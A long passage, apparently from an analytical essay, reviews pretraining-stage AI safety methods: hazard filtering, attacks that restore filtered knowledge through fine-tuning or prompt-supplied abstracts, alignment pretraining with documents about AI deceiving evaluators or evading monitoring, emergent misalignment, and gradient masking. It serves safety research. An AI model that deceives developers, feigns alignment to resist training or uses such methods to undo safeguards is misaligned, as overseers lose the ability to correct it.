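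Besides filtering, the team also tried adding false information about the sensitive topics during midtraining. They had a language model rewrite the sensitive papers with errors, some subtle and some glaring. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and the models' scores rose on several tests. The team thinks the false papers may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

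### Putting the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well the filtering withstands tampering by fine-tuning their models on the sensitive papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted relearning the material throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as the best post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles restored none of the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text.

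This obstacle is small in absolute terms. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the tokens the model was trained on. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such fine-tuning run takes about 10 hours on a single chip and costs about $50. They also removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for about $80 or less, even in the largest model, which has 3 billion weights.

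Both estimates assume the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues think finding it may be the harder part, since the WMDP data sets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. This argument is stronger for scattered or unpublished laboratory knowledge than for protein sequences, which anyone can download from a public database.

An attacker can also get around the filter by putting hazardous text in the prompt, because filtered models can still use it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of sensitive papers. Each question was hard for a non-expert to answer without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but every combination of safeguards failed when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

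This weakness matters more for models that can search the web, because they can find the abstract themselves. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could also find the abstract, so the model adds little. That argument is weaker for an agent that can find, read and combine many papers much faster than a person.

### Anthropic's filter for weapons knowledge

In August 2025, Anthropic published its own experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had no labelled documents to start from, so they generated some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had the model answer ordinary science questions to produce harmless documents, and had a version that does not refuse requests answer WMDP questions to produce harmful ones.

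They then compared several classifiers on these documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best when given written rules about harmful content, with an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole data set, so one version of the filter ran the small model first and then used Sonnet to check its results.

When the team trained models on the filtered data, this two-step filter performed worst of the three they tried, slightly raising the model's score on the harmful questions instead of lowering it. The team attributes this to differences between real web pages and the artificial documents they had used to rank the classifiers. A developer that relied on the F1 scores alone would have finalized its training data with a filter that didn't work.

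The small model on its own made the best filter. To compare like with like, the team drew the filtered data from a larger pool, so that both models trained on the same number of examples. At the chosen threshold, accuracy on the harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's lead over guessing:

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 33\%$$

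The other two-thirds remained. Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of 0.4 points, so the fall could be anywhere from 2.1 to 3.7 points. The team also chose the threshold after seeing results for several, which tends to make the chosen one look slightly better than it is. Scores for prose, code, general knowledge and ordinary chemistry and biology showed no significant drop, while mathematics scores rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

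The effect is smaller than in Deep Ignorance, but it would be unfair to rank the two filters on this basis, because Anthropic's filter covered more kinds of weapon and there was less knowledge to remove. Anthropic's unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance, compared with 18.0 for the unfiltered model in Deep Ignorance. The smaller margin also makes the result harder to measure precisely.

### Filtering single tokens

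A document filter either discards a whole page because of a few hazardous sentences or keeps those sentences because the rest of the page is harmless. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. In their data, a document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were about medicine.

Nobody had labelled millions of single tokens by hand, so Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. They took an existing autoencoder for Gemma 2, an open model from Google, and found 600 features connected with medicine. They labelled a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly. They then labelled any neighbouring token that activated at least one medical feature, and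 repeated this step until no more tokens qualified. This is meant to label all three words in "insert the catheter" instead of only "catheter".

The autoencoder was too slow for the whole data set. Rathi and Radford used it to label 8.2 million tokens, then trained a fast classifier on the results. The classifier reads the text in both directions because the words on either side of "virus" can show whether it is about medicine or computers. The final version, built on a model with 224 million weights, had an F1 score of 0.894 on web pages. ModernBERT-Large, a larger model, scored 0.812.

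They tried two ways of using the labels. Masking lets the model read a medical token but does not train it to predict that token. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

The experiments used models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. They measured the effect of filtering as a loss of computing power, meaning how much less training an unfiltered model would need to become equally bad at predicting medical text. For the largest model, this was about 7,000 times less with token removal and about 30 times less with whole-document filtering. The gap widened as the models grew.

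On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall noticeably, though token filtering slightly reduced their knowledge of biology. The filtered models were also easier to train to refuse medical questions, which counters the concern that a model must understand a hazard to refuse to help with it. After refusal training, the model with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing many more ordinary requests.

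All of this depends on good labels. The best classifier still disagreed with the autoencoder on about 11% of tokens, and adding even a little random error made the filter much less effective. A lower threshold can make up for a weak classifier, but the model then loses more of its harmless knowledge. Labels for whole sentences or documents are easier to produce and worked almost as well for training the token classifier, so a developer may not need a suitable autoencoder. Rathi and Radford got their labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training, but the developer of the most capable model has no stronger model to use.

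In their experiments, a filter introduced 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective than one that ran from the beginning. The models had at most 521 million weights, but the result supports the argument that a developer needs its filter ready on the first day of the run.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also trained models on the medical text that a filter had removed, but in reverse. Once every 50 training steps, they made a single update in the opposite direction, which made the model worse at predicting a sample of that text. They then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. At 1 billion weights, the model trained with filtering alone needed about 100,000 tokens, while the model with the extra updates needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many.

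At 5,000 tokens a paper, that is the difference between 20 papers and about 400. Both amounts are far below the 305 million tokens in Deep Ignorance, but the experiments are hard to compare because Glarou and Jaggi used much smaller models and measured how well a model predicts medical text instead of whether it can answer questions.

Their method may also be able to start later than the filter. Models in which the extra updates began 60% of the way through training resisted fine-tuning better than models that had them from the start. At 521 million weights, however, the late start did more damage to general knowledge and biology than an early start, which kept about 85% of the resistance. A developer could therefore decide on these updates during the run, as long as it had filtered the data beforehand and kept the removed documents.

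### What a filter costs and what takes the time

Suppose a developer has 15 trillion tokens of text and a blocklist flags a tenth of them. A classifier with 0.4 billion weights, about the size of ModernBERT-Large, then reads 1.5 trillion tokens. Reading takes about two operations per weight per token, compared with six for training:

$$2 \times (0.4 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{12}) = 1.2 \times 10^{21} \text{ operations}$$

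In a training run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, this is 0.00024% of the total. A token filter has to process all the training data, but one with 224 million weights would still need only about $6.7 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or 0.0013% of the total.

The share was higher in Deep Ignorance, at 0.83%, because the model was much smaller. About two-thirds of that came from the large language model that labelled and rewrote documents, and a larger training run would not by itself increase this part.

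Counting operations somewhat understates how long filtering takes. O'Brien and colleagues ran their filter on 80 chips for a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, while training one model took about 15,600. The filter used 18% as much chip time as the training run, a share that is probably this high because the chips spent much of the time waiting for slower work such as reading files and searching for keywords. At the same rate, filtering a data set of 15 trillion tokens would occupy 1,000 chips for a little over three days, which is still short compared with the months of preparation before a large run.

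Labelling takes longer because it needs experts. O'Brien and colleagues could start from WMDP, which had already cost more than $200,000 to build and covers harmless stand-ins for the real hazards. A developer that wants to filter the real hazards needs specialists who can recognise them. It also has to guard their work, since a well-labelled collection of hazardous documents would be useful to the people the filter is meant to stop. O'Brien and colleagues kept their collection of removed documents private for a similar reason, even though most of it was ordinary biology.

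Choosing filtering thresholds takes time because the developer can only judge them properly by training models. In the Deep Ignorance setup, each model took about five days to train on 128 chips. Training an unfiltered model and four filtered ones would take 25 days one after another, or five days in parallel on 640 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, all five would cost about $156,000, which is trivial for a large developer.

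A developer can spend money to avoid that delay, but it may still have to repeat the whole comparison. Anthropic's two-step filter looked good until the team trained a model on the filtered data. When that happens, someone has to read the documents the filter missed, work out what went wrong, correct the labels and train more models. Two or three rounds could easily take a few months, and a developer that plans for only one is relying on its first labels being good enough.

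The developer can reuse much of this work for the next model, including the labels, classifier and test questions. If it also stores each document's score, it can change the threshold without running the classifier again. It then only has to process new text, unless the list of hazards changes.

### Forecasting the hazards

The list may well change, because the developer writes it months before anyone uses the model. OpenAI's ratings show how quickly a hazard can grow. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time at a launch, as a precaution. Seven months later, *Path to Astra* (September 2026) named GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model at the next level, Critical.

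The developer in the earlier example settled its filter on 1 January and released its model on 1 October. If the year was 2026, it would have finished its hazard list before OpenAI had treated any launch as High in cybersecurity, and released its model a month after OpenAI first announced a launch at Critical. To get the list right, it would have had to predict in January which techniques a model released in October could use to cause harm.

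A filter built for one hazard can be useless for another. The Deep Ignorance classifier learned to recognise sensitive biology partly by contrast with other subjects, and its examples of harmless text included papers on offensive cybersecurity. Adding cybersecurity to the list of hazards later would have meant relabelling those papers, collecting more examples, retraining the classifier and running the comparisons again.

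It is also uncertain how much filtering could limit a model's hacking ability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small part of the training data. They contrast this with tendencies such as using toxic language, where other researchers have found that filtering can even make a model easier to attack. Hacking skill may be somewhere in between. Some of it is knowledge of particular techniques, but much of it probably comes from general programming ability, which developers want to keep. Removing guides to known attacks might do little to limit a model that can find new flaws by reading code.

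More capable models could also make biology filters less effective. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a handful supplied in the prompt. A threshold that was safe for the last model would then be too high for the next one, and the developer would have to lower it before it had the new model to test.

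The list may also have to cover knowledge that would help the model itself misbehave. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic propose removing research papers that describe how an AI system could deceive or sabotage its developer, and Rathi and Radford mention text about how developers test and monitor their models. This knowledge could matter from the first day of internal use, so the developer has less time between writing the list and needing it to be right. Many filters still cover much less. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers filtered out personal data and explicit content, and left detection of individual harms to future models.

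Since adding knowledge is easier than removing it, a developer can allow for a bad forecast by removing more than seems necessary. Rathi and Radford expect that training the model on the dual-use text later would take fairly little compute. The developer could even release a filtered model to the public and give trusted users a more knowledgeable version. But the public version may be worse at ordinary work in the same subject, which would be a serious drawback for a product that people use mainly to write software.

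Removing too much only helps with subjects the developer already suspects are hazardous. If a new kind of hazard emerges after the data freeze, the relevant documents are probably already in the training data, and the developer has to rely on safeguards outside the base model.

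## Adding text that shapes the model's behaviour

A developer can also add text to the pretraining data to influence how the finished model behaves. The text might describe AI systems acting well, show someone refusing a harmful request, or explain why an action is harmful. Unlike a hazard filter, which limits what the model knows, this text is meant to change how the model uses its knowledge.

### How text about AI could influence a model

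If a text begins "You are an AI assistant" and then describes a situation, a base model has to predict what an AI assistant would do next. Its only evidence is the text it trained on, which includes film scripts and novels about murderous computers, and research papers on how AI systems might deceive people.

If most of that text shows AI systems behaving badly, the model may learn to predict bad behaviour from an AI assistant, and then produce it when it plays that part. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A model is misaligned if it pursues something other than what its developers intend, for example by deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alignment prior" for the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when it plays a particular character.

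The broader idea that models learn motives as well as facts from pretraining has support inside the industry. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Amodei as writing that models inherit many humanlike motivations from pretraining. If he and Tice and colleagues are right, the proportions of data a developer chooses affect safety, even if the developer is only trying to improve coding or mathematics scores.

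### The Alignment Pretraining experiment

Tice and colleagues tested the hypothesis on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They used the same amount of data as Deep Ignorance and much the same training method.

To test models for misalignment, the researchers first gave Claude Opus 4.5 articles and podcast transcripts about AI safety and had it write 2,671 questions. Each question puts an AI in a difficult situation and offers two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make it loyal to the developers' goals or make it loyal to the AI's own goals and hide this from evaluators. The misalignment score is the share of questions on which a model picks the bad action, averaged over four phrasings and both orders of the answers.

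Other language models then wrote documents about similar situations. For each question, they wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI acts well and about as many in which it acts badly, each explaining why the AI rejected the alternative. The nearly 15 million documents, about 11 billion tokens in total, included research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots. The team wrote no documents for another 1,503 questions, based on a textbook, so that it could check whether any effect carried over to new situations.

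The team compared four models. One trained on ordinary data. Another trained on data from which a blocklist had removed most text about AI, which came to 9.3% of the pretraining data. The remaining two trained on the ordinary data plus 5.5 billion tokens of the new documents, about 1% of the total. One received the documents about bad behaviour and the other received those about good behaviour.

| Training data | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions | After post-training, textbook questions |
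|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The documents about good behaviour cut the base models' score from 45% to 9%. The effect was about as large on the textbook questions, so the models had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

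Removing text about AI helped much less than adding documents. A possible reason is that the filtered model had seen very few examples of an AI in a high-stakes situation, whereas the added documents often show an AI considering the harmful action and rejecting it. Combining the two methods lowered the base model's score to 4%, but most of the extra benefit disappeared after post-training.

The documents about bad behaviour raised the score from 45% to 51% and had no effect on the textbook questions. Random guessing would score 50%, so this rise mostly shows that the model stopped favouring the good action. Another model, which received such documents only in midtraining, scored 67%, which is better evidence of harm.

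### What survives later training

Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The post-trained scores in the table come from tests that used a prompt with instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless. The ordinary model improved to 34%, still much worse than the 9% of the model that had trained on good behaviour.

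The model trained on bad behaviour did better after post-training than the ordinary model, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the hypothesis. The team suggests that early training on bad behaviour may have given the model a clearer representation of it, which post-training could suppress more easily. But the model that was trained on the bad documents only in midtraining still scored 42% after post-training, so this explanation would hold only if the timing of the exposure matters.

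The post-training was also fairly basic. It included no reinforcement learning, and its safety examples were mostly about refusing harmful requests, not deception or seeking power. Two Allen Institute models of similar size, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, scored 8% and 13% on the same questions with the same prompt, without any of the added documents. Both had far more training overall. A developer with a thorough post-training process might therefore reach a similar score without changing its pretraining data.

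Tice and colleagues argue that the documents could still be useful in that case. A model might pick up a bad goal early in post-training and then feign good behaviour so that further training does not change the goal. A model that starts post-training with better tendencies might be less likely to do this, though they did not test this idea.

They did test two kinds of further fine-tuning. The first used 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions, and the models generally kept the scores they had after post-training. Models trained without the added documents did too, so the result doesn't show that the documents make good behaviour more durable. The second used bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. All four models then showed emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material makes a model behave badly in general,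 and none of the pretraining mixtures gave consistent protection.

### The cost to other skills

The documents about good behaviour lowered the average score on seven tests of ability from 49% to 45%. Instruction-following did not change, and broad academic knowledge fell by two points. The largest falls were in school science, from 85% to 74%, and physical common sense, from 66% to 55%. The fall in physical common sense looks serious because each question in that test has two options, so guessing scores 50%.

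However, the losses were inconsistent. When the team added the same documents to the filtered data, science and common sense scores hardly changed, but the mathematics score fell from 35% to 24%. This inconsistency looks partly like random variation between training runs. The team had the resources for only one run of each kind, so it could not measure how much variation to expect.

### How far the test is from real work

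The misalignment score measures which of two described actions a model picks in a single reply. To deceive someone during a long task, an agent has to notice the opportunity without being given a list of options, work out how to take it, and carry out the plan over many steps, often with tools. Models with 6.9 billion parameters cannot do this reliably, and Tice and colleagues say their results reflect a model's propensities rather than its ability to act on them.

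A capable model can also easily identify the bad action in each question. To validate the questions, the team gave them to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which chose the bad action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. This confirms that the questions have clear answers, but it leaves almost no room to measure an improvement in a frontier model, so the developer of such a model would need a harder test to tell whether the documents had worked.

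### Earlier experiments with safer text

The case for acting during pretraining also draws on experiments with simpler kinds of bad behaviour. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models with 124 million weights on 3.3 billion tokens and compared five alternatives to ordinary pretraining. The best overall was conditional training. Software scores each sentence, for instance for offensiveness, and places a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. Training then maximises the probability of the markers and sentences together:

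$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \log \pi_\theta(c^1, x^1, \ldots, c^n, x^n)$$

Here $x^i$ is a sentence, $c^i$ is its marker, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to the whole sequence. When the model is used, the prompt starts with the "good" marker, and the model continues with the kind of sentence that followed this marker in training. The model can therefore learn from offensive text without imitating it.

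Conditional training cut the average toxicity score, a classifier's estimate of the probability that a text is offensive, from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Korbak and colleagues also trained a model the ordinary way on half the data and used the markers only for the rest. On a test of leaking personal information, this model scored 0.0018, while a model trained with the markers throughout scored 0.0013. The gap grew when the markers covered only the last tenth of the data. Developers usually use a much smaller share of data than a tenth for fine-tuning, so the comparison gave the late start an advantage.

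The models were still vulnerable to an automated attacker, which kept finding prompts that produced worse text through all ten rounds of testing. But the method was practical enough for commercial use. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google used a version of it in PaLM 2, with markers on only a fraction of the data.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models with 1.7 billion weights would comply with harmful requests. Two classifiers scored web documents from 0 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). A language model rewrote documents that scored 1 to 3 to explain the risks. For example, it turned a page about postcards of lynchings into a parent's explanation to a child. It turned documents that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which someone refuses a harmful request, then turned those conversations into articles on ethics.

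The team added these kinds of text one after another. They gave every model the same kind of post-training, fine-tuned each one on school mathematics, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
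| With articles on ethics as well | 20.0% |
| With warning tags as well | 8.4% |

The tags in the last row are special tokens that the team scattered through harmful documents. When the model generates text, a search procedure looks one token ahead and discards the half of the continuations most likely to lead to a tag. Anyone who holds the weights can turn this procedure off, so 20.0% is probably the better estimate for a stolen or downloaded model.

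Training on only the safest text made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. Given this result, a developer should not expect a hazard filter to improve the model's behaviour. The result does not contradict Deep Ignorance, which removed specific facts and tested whether the model knew them.

Before the fine-tuning on mathematics, harmful requests rarely succeeded with either the ordinary model or the model trained with all the new text and the tags. The fine-tuning nearly quadrupled their success rate with the ordinary model but raised it only slightly with the other. A developer that tested the two models straight after post-training would have seen little benefit from the new text. Tice and colleagues found no such deterioration in their own ordinary model, but they used different fine-tuning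 data and measured a different behaviour.

In a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, several of the same researchers varied when the rewritten text and refusals were introduced. With ordinary text generation, the safest base models began receiving them after 20% or 60% of the 600 billion training tokens. With the tag-based search, introducing them from the beginning worked best. Models that received them early also refused fewer harmless requests.

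If a developer started adding its documents 20% of the way through a 100-day run, it would have another 20 days to finish them. But until that point the models trained only on text that the classifiers had scored as safe, so the developer would still have to score its data before the run began.

### Preparing the documents before the freeze

The developer needs a settled description of the behaviour it wants, detailed enough to decide individual cases. In one of Tice and colleagues' questions, an AI that monitors other agents notices them buying chemicals that could be combined into something dangerous, but its instructions don't list this as a harm. The intended answer is to flag the purchases for human review. A developer that agrees might still have to decide what the AI should do if nobody responds, or if the buyer is its own user.

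Tice and colleagues leave open which values a model should have. Some developers have written principles to start from, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude. As Transformer explains, the constitution relies on the model already understanding words such as "helpful" and "harmless". Turning principles into thousands of examples is likely to reveal cases where the developer's own staff disagree.

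Producing the documents is cheap by comparison. Tice and colleagues paid about $500 for each billion tokens from commercial models. For a run of 15 trillion tokens, a 1% share would be 150 billion tokens:

$$150 \times \$500 = \$75{,}000$$

A larger model may need a different share, but money is unlikely to be the obstacle. Choosing the right kind of document is harder. The team also tried fiction in midtraining, including public-domain novels rewritten to give characters such as Huckleberry Finn a loyal AI companion. The stories worked much less well than the targeted documents. This may be because most of a story's tokens describe plot and scenery, or because the targeted documents closely resemble the test.

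If the second explanation is right, the developer has to predict the situations in which its model might misbehave, much as it has to predict hazards for a filter. The results of a personality test give some support to that explanation. The documents barely changed the base models' scores for traits such as openness and agreeableness, which suggests their effect was fairly narrow.

The documents also need checking. The set about good behaviour contains roughly 7.5 million documents, which would take one person about 250,000 hours to read at two minutes each, so the developer can only read a sample and check the rest with software. The developer should also check the documents against its own filter, because a story about an AI that decides not to evade monitoring may explain how to evade it. Tice and colleagues suggest adding good examples while filtering out discussions of monitoring techniques.

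Finally, the developer has to look for side effects by training models with and without the documents. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 chip-hours, or a little over three days on 256 chips, and cost about $35,000. Five runs with the documents and five without would cost about $350,000 and show roughly how much the results vary by chance. The tests should include harmless requests on sensitive subjects, because a model trained on many refusals may refuse too much. Maini and colleagues tried 300 such requests and found no overall loss of helpfulness, although their introduction mentions a modest increase in refusals.

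All of this could take a few weeks if the developer already knows what behaviour it wants. Agreeing on a description of that behaviour could take much longer, and more computing power would not shorten that work.

### Revising the wanted behaviour after the run

The developer in the earlier example has to choose a description of the AI's behaviour in January that it will still want when it releases the model in October. Suppose its documents show an AI that always accepts changes to its own goals, and in June the developer decides that the AI should openly object to some of them. The developer can change the examples used in post-training, but the base model has already trained on millions of documents that describe the old behaviour. If pretraining has a lasting effect, as the developer assumed when it added the documents, that effect now works against the revision.

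The evidence on how hard it would be to change the old behaviour is indirect. Tice and colleagues cite research in which models resisted further training and drifted back towards what they had learned in pretraining, but saw no such drift when they fine-tuned their own models on code and multiple-choice questions. Post-training also brought the model trained on bad behaviour down from 51% to 21%, so at this model size post-training could overcome much of what the documents had taught. Text added at the end of pretraining also had a large effect.

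These experiments compared good behaviour with plainly bad behaviour. A revision would usually be subtler. The model might follow the new description in situations that post-training covers and the old one elsewhere. A developer can reduce this risk by using pretraining documents only for behaviour it is unlikely to reconsider, such as not deceiving its own staff, and leaving rules that are more likely to change to post-training.

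## Choosing the architecture and training method

Filters and added documents change what a model is trained on. A developer can also change the model's design or the way training adjusts its weights, for example to keep hazardous knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can later delete. These choices may have to come even earlier than choices about data, because so much of the developer's software depends on them.

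### When developers settle the design

A new architecture may require changes to the training code, its kernels and the system that runs the finished model for users, whereas removing documents requires no changes to this software. The training code splits a large model across thousands of chips, so it depends on the number and size of the layers. Engineers tune the kernels, small programs that carry out particular operations on a chip, to the design. The system that runs the finished model has to support the design by the time internal use begins. Predictions from small models may also need to be redone, because they hold only for larger models of a similar design.

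Suppose the developer in the earlier example needs three months to write this software and test a new design before it can settle its data on 1 January. It then has to choose the design by 1 October of the previous year, and the lead time to release grows from nine months to twelve.

Past projects fit this order of work fairly well, since the Olmo 3, Llama 3 and GPT-4.5 teams all did trial runs before the main one. Meta also kept Llama 3 close to the standard transformer architecture so that training would be stable. But none of the accounts of these projects dates the architecture decision or separates it from work on data and hardware. The three months are therefore an assumption, and some developers may settle the design and the data at about the same time.

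Developers can also make some changes late, as the GPT-4.5 team did when it repaired its training software. Other changes, such as conditional training, need little new software. A safety method needs a long lead time only if it affects many parts of the system.

### Gradient routing

When a data filter misses a hazardous document, the model learns from it as it would from any other. Gradient routing is a training method meant to limit the damage from such mistakes by confining what the model learns about a subject to one part of the model.

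In ordinary training, the program works backwards from the prediction error to calculate a gradient for each weight, which shows how changing that weight would change the error. It then adjusts all the weights accordingly. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking some of these adjustments depending on the text. For a unit $v$ that feeds into other units $u$, their method multiplies each path back from the error $L$ by a number $\alpha$:

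$$\frac{\tilde{\partial} L}{\tilde{\partial} v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{(v,u)} \, \frac{\tilde{\partial} L}{\tilde{\partial} u} \, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary training. If an $\alpha$ is 0, no learning passes back along its path. The researchers set these numbers separately for different pieces of text to choose where the model learns from each one.

The team tested the method on a model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. They wanted to remove its ability to predict stories that mention forests, trees or woodlands, which made up a fifth of the total. They added units to some layers and, on chosen tokens in the forest stories, lowered or reversed the learning rate for the original units in those layers, so the added units did most of the learning from those tokens. After training, they deleted the added units and briefly fine-tuned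 the model on the other stories to repair the damage.

When every forest story had a label, the model trained without those stories was the hardest to retrain on them. When some labels were missing, gradient routing worked better than filtering, even after the team retrained the models on 64 forest stories. But gradient routing also made the model worse at predicting the other stories, especially when the team routed more text.

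Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage to what they call absorption. Once the added units have learned about forests from labelled stories, they also help predict the unlabelled ones. This reduces the model's errors on those stories, so the original units learn less from them.

A comparison with another architecture supports this explanation. In that design, labelled forest stories passed through one module, and all other stories passed through a second. Deleting the forest module failed to remove the model's knowledge of forests unless every forest story had a label, because the second module had learned from the unlabelled ones.

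The team also tried to remove virology from a model with 0.7 billion weights. They routed only 20 tokens, including "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units initially hurt the model's performance on general text slightly more than on sensitive biology. The team then fine-tuned the model on general text to repair the damage and retrained it on two sensitive documents.

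The results are easier to read as perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text and equals $e^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the average prediction error per token. After the repair and retraining, perplexity was about 20% higher than before the deletion on sensitive biology and 3% higher on general text. The method had partly separated sensitive biology from general text, but the model may still contain a lot of virology knowledge.

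### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) revised the method in *Beyond Data Filtering* to do less damage to other knowledge. The earlier version blocks the error signal partway through the network, which also distorts the adjustments to other weights. Their version, selective gradient masking, calculates every adjustment normally and then discards the unwanted ones.

The developer first reserves a few units in every layer, along with a few attention heads, the parts that pass information between tokens. A classifier then sorts the text into hazardous, harmless and uncertain, and the training program treats each group differently:

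| Label | Reserved weights during prediction | Weights that learn from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | On | Reserved weights only |
| Harmless | Off | All other weights |
| Uncertain | On | All weights |

Switching the reserved weights off for some of the harmless text trains the rest of the model to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which removes most of what they learned.

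The result is still an ordinary transformer, so the system that serves it to users should need little change. The training code may need more, because it normally adds up the adjustments from many documents at once and here it has to keep the labelled groups apart. Cloud and colleagues needed only a few lines of extra code for gradient routing. But both teams worked with small models, so their experience is weak evidence of how much engineering a cluster of 100,000 chips would need.

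### What happens to wrongly labelled text

To control the labelling errors exactly, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million weights. They trained it on children's stories in English and Spanish and left some of the Spanish unlabelled, as if a classifier had missed it.

When 20% of the Spanish had no label, the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without any masking. After the team deleted the reserved weights, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The team calls the ratio of these numbers leakage:

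$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%$$

Leakage is 100% by definition with a data filter, because text the filter misses has its full effect on the model. Masking kept leakage between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, and leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

If this held for much larger models, a developer could start training with a mediocre classifier instead of waiting for a better one, which would shorten the lead time. But the largest Llama 3 model has more than 6,000 times as many weights as the largest model in this test, so the trend is weak evidence about frontier scale. The developer would still have to know which subject to label, and the model would have no weights reserved for a new hazard that emerged during training.

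The team also looked for absorption directly by measuring how strongly each language changed each part of the model. The reserved weights responded much more to unlabelled Spanish than to English, as expected if absorption occurs, but the other weights responded about equally to both. The team suggests that the direction of the adjustments matters as well as their size, but the mechanism is still only partly explained.

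A classifier can also mislabel harmless text as hazardous. Only the reserved weights then learn from that text, so the developer loses most of the text's benefit, much as with filtering. Across simulated classifiers of varying accuracy, masking usually left the model worse at English than filtering did. Masking was better at removing the model's Spanish ability, except when the classifier caught all the Spanish text.

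There is conflicting evidence about how much this protection matters for larger models. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to change a model's behaviour. That research found that the number of documents needed stays roughly constant as models grow, and Shilov and colleagues infer that larger models need more accurate filters. Rathi and Radford, however, found that their filters became more effective as models grew. Their experiments are better evidence about filters than an analogy with poisoning because they measured the removal of knowledge directly, but the largest model they tested had 1.8 billion weights.

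### What masking costs

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 units for biology. They labeled the articles with Wikipedia's own classifier. They then compared masking to two data filters, a weak one that removed biology articles and a strict one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

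The researchers measured the damage as a compute penalty. They trained four unfiltered models of different sizes and fitted a curve that relates prediction error $\ell$ to training compute $C$:

$$\ell = a\,C^{-b}, \qquad \text{penalty} = 1 - \frac{C_{\text{equivalent}}}{C_{\text{actual}}}$$

$C_{\text{equivalent}}$ is the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same error. A penalty of 5% means the model performs like an unfiltered one trained with 95% of the compute.

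| Subject | Masking | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

Masking removed the most biology, with a 5% penalty on general knowledge (6% elsewhere in the paper). A 100-day run on 100,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour costs $480 million, and making up for a 5% penalty would take about $25 million of extra computing. That is far more than running a filter costs, though a large developer could afford it.

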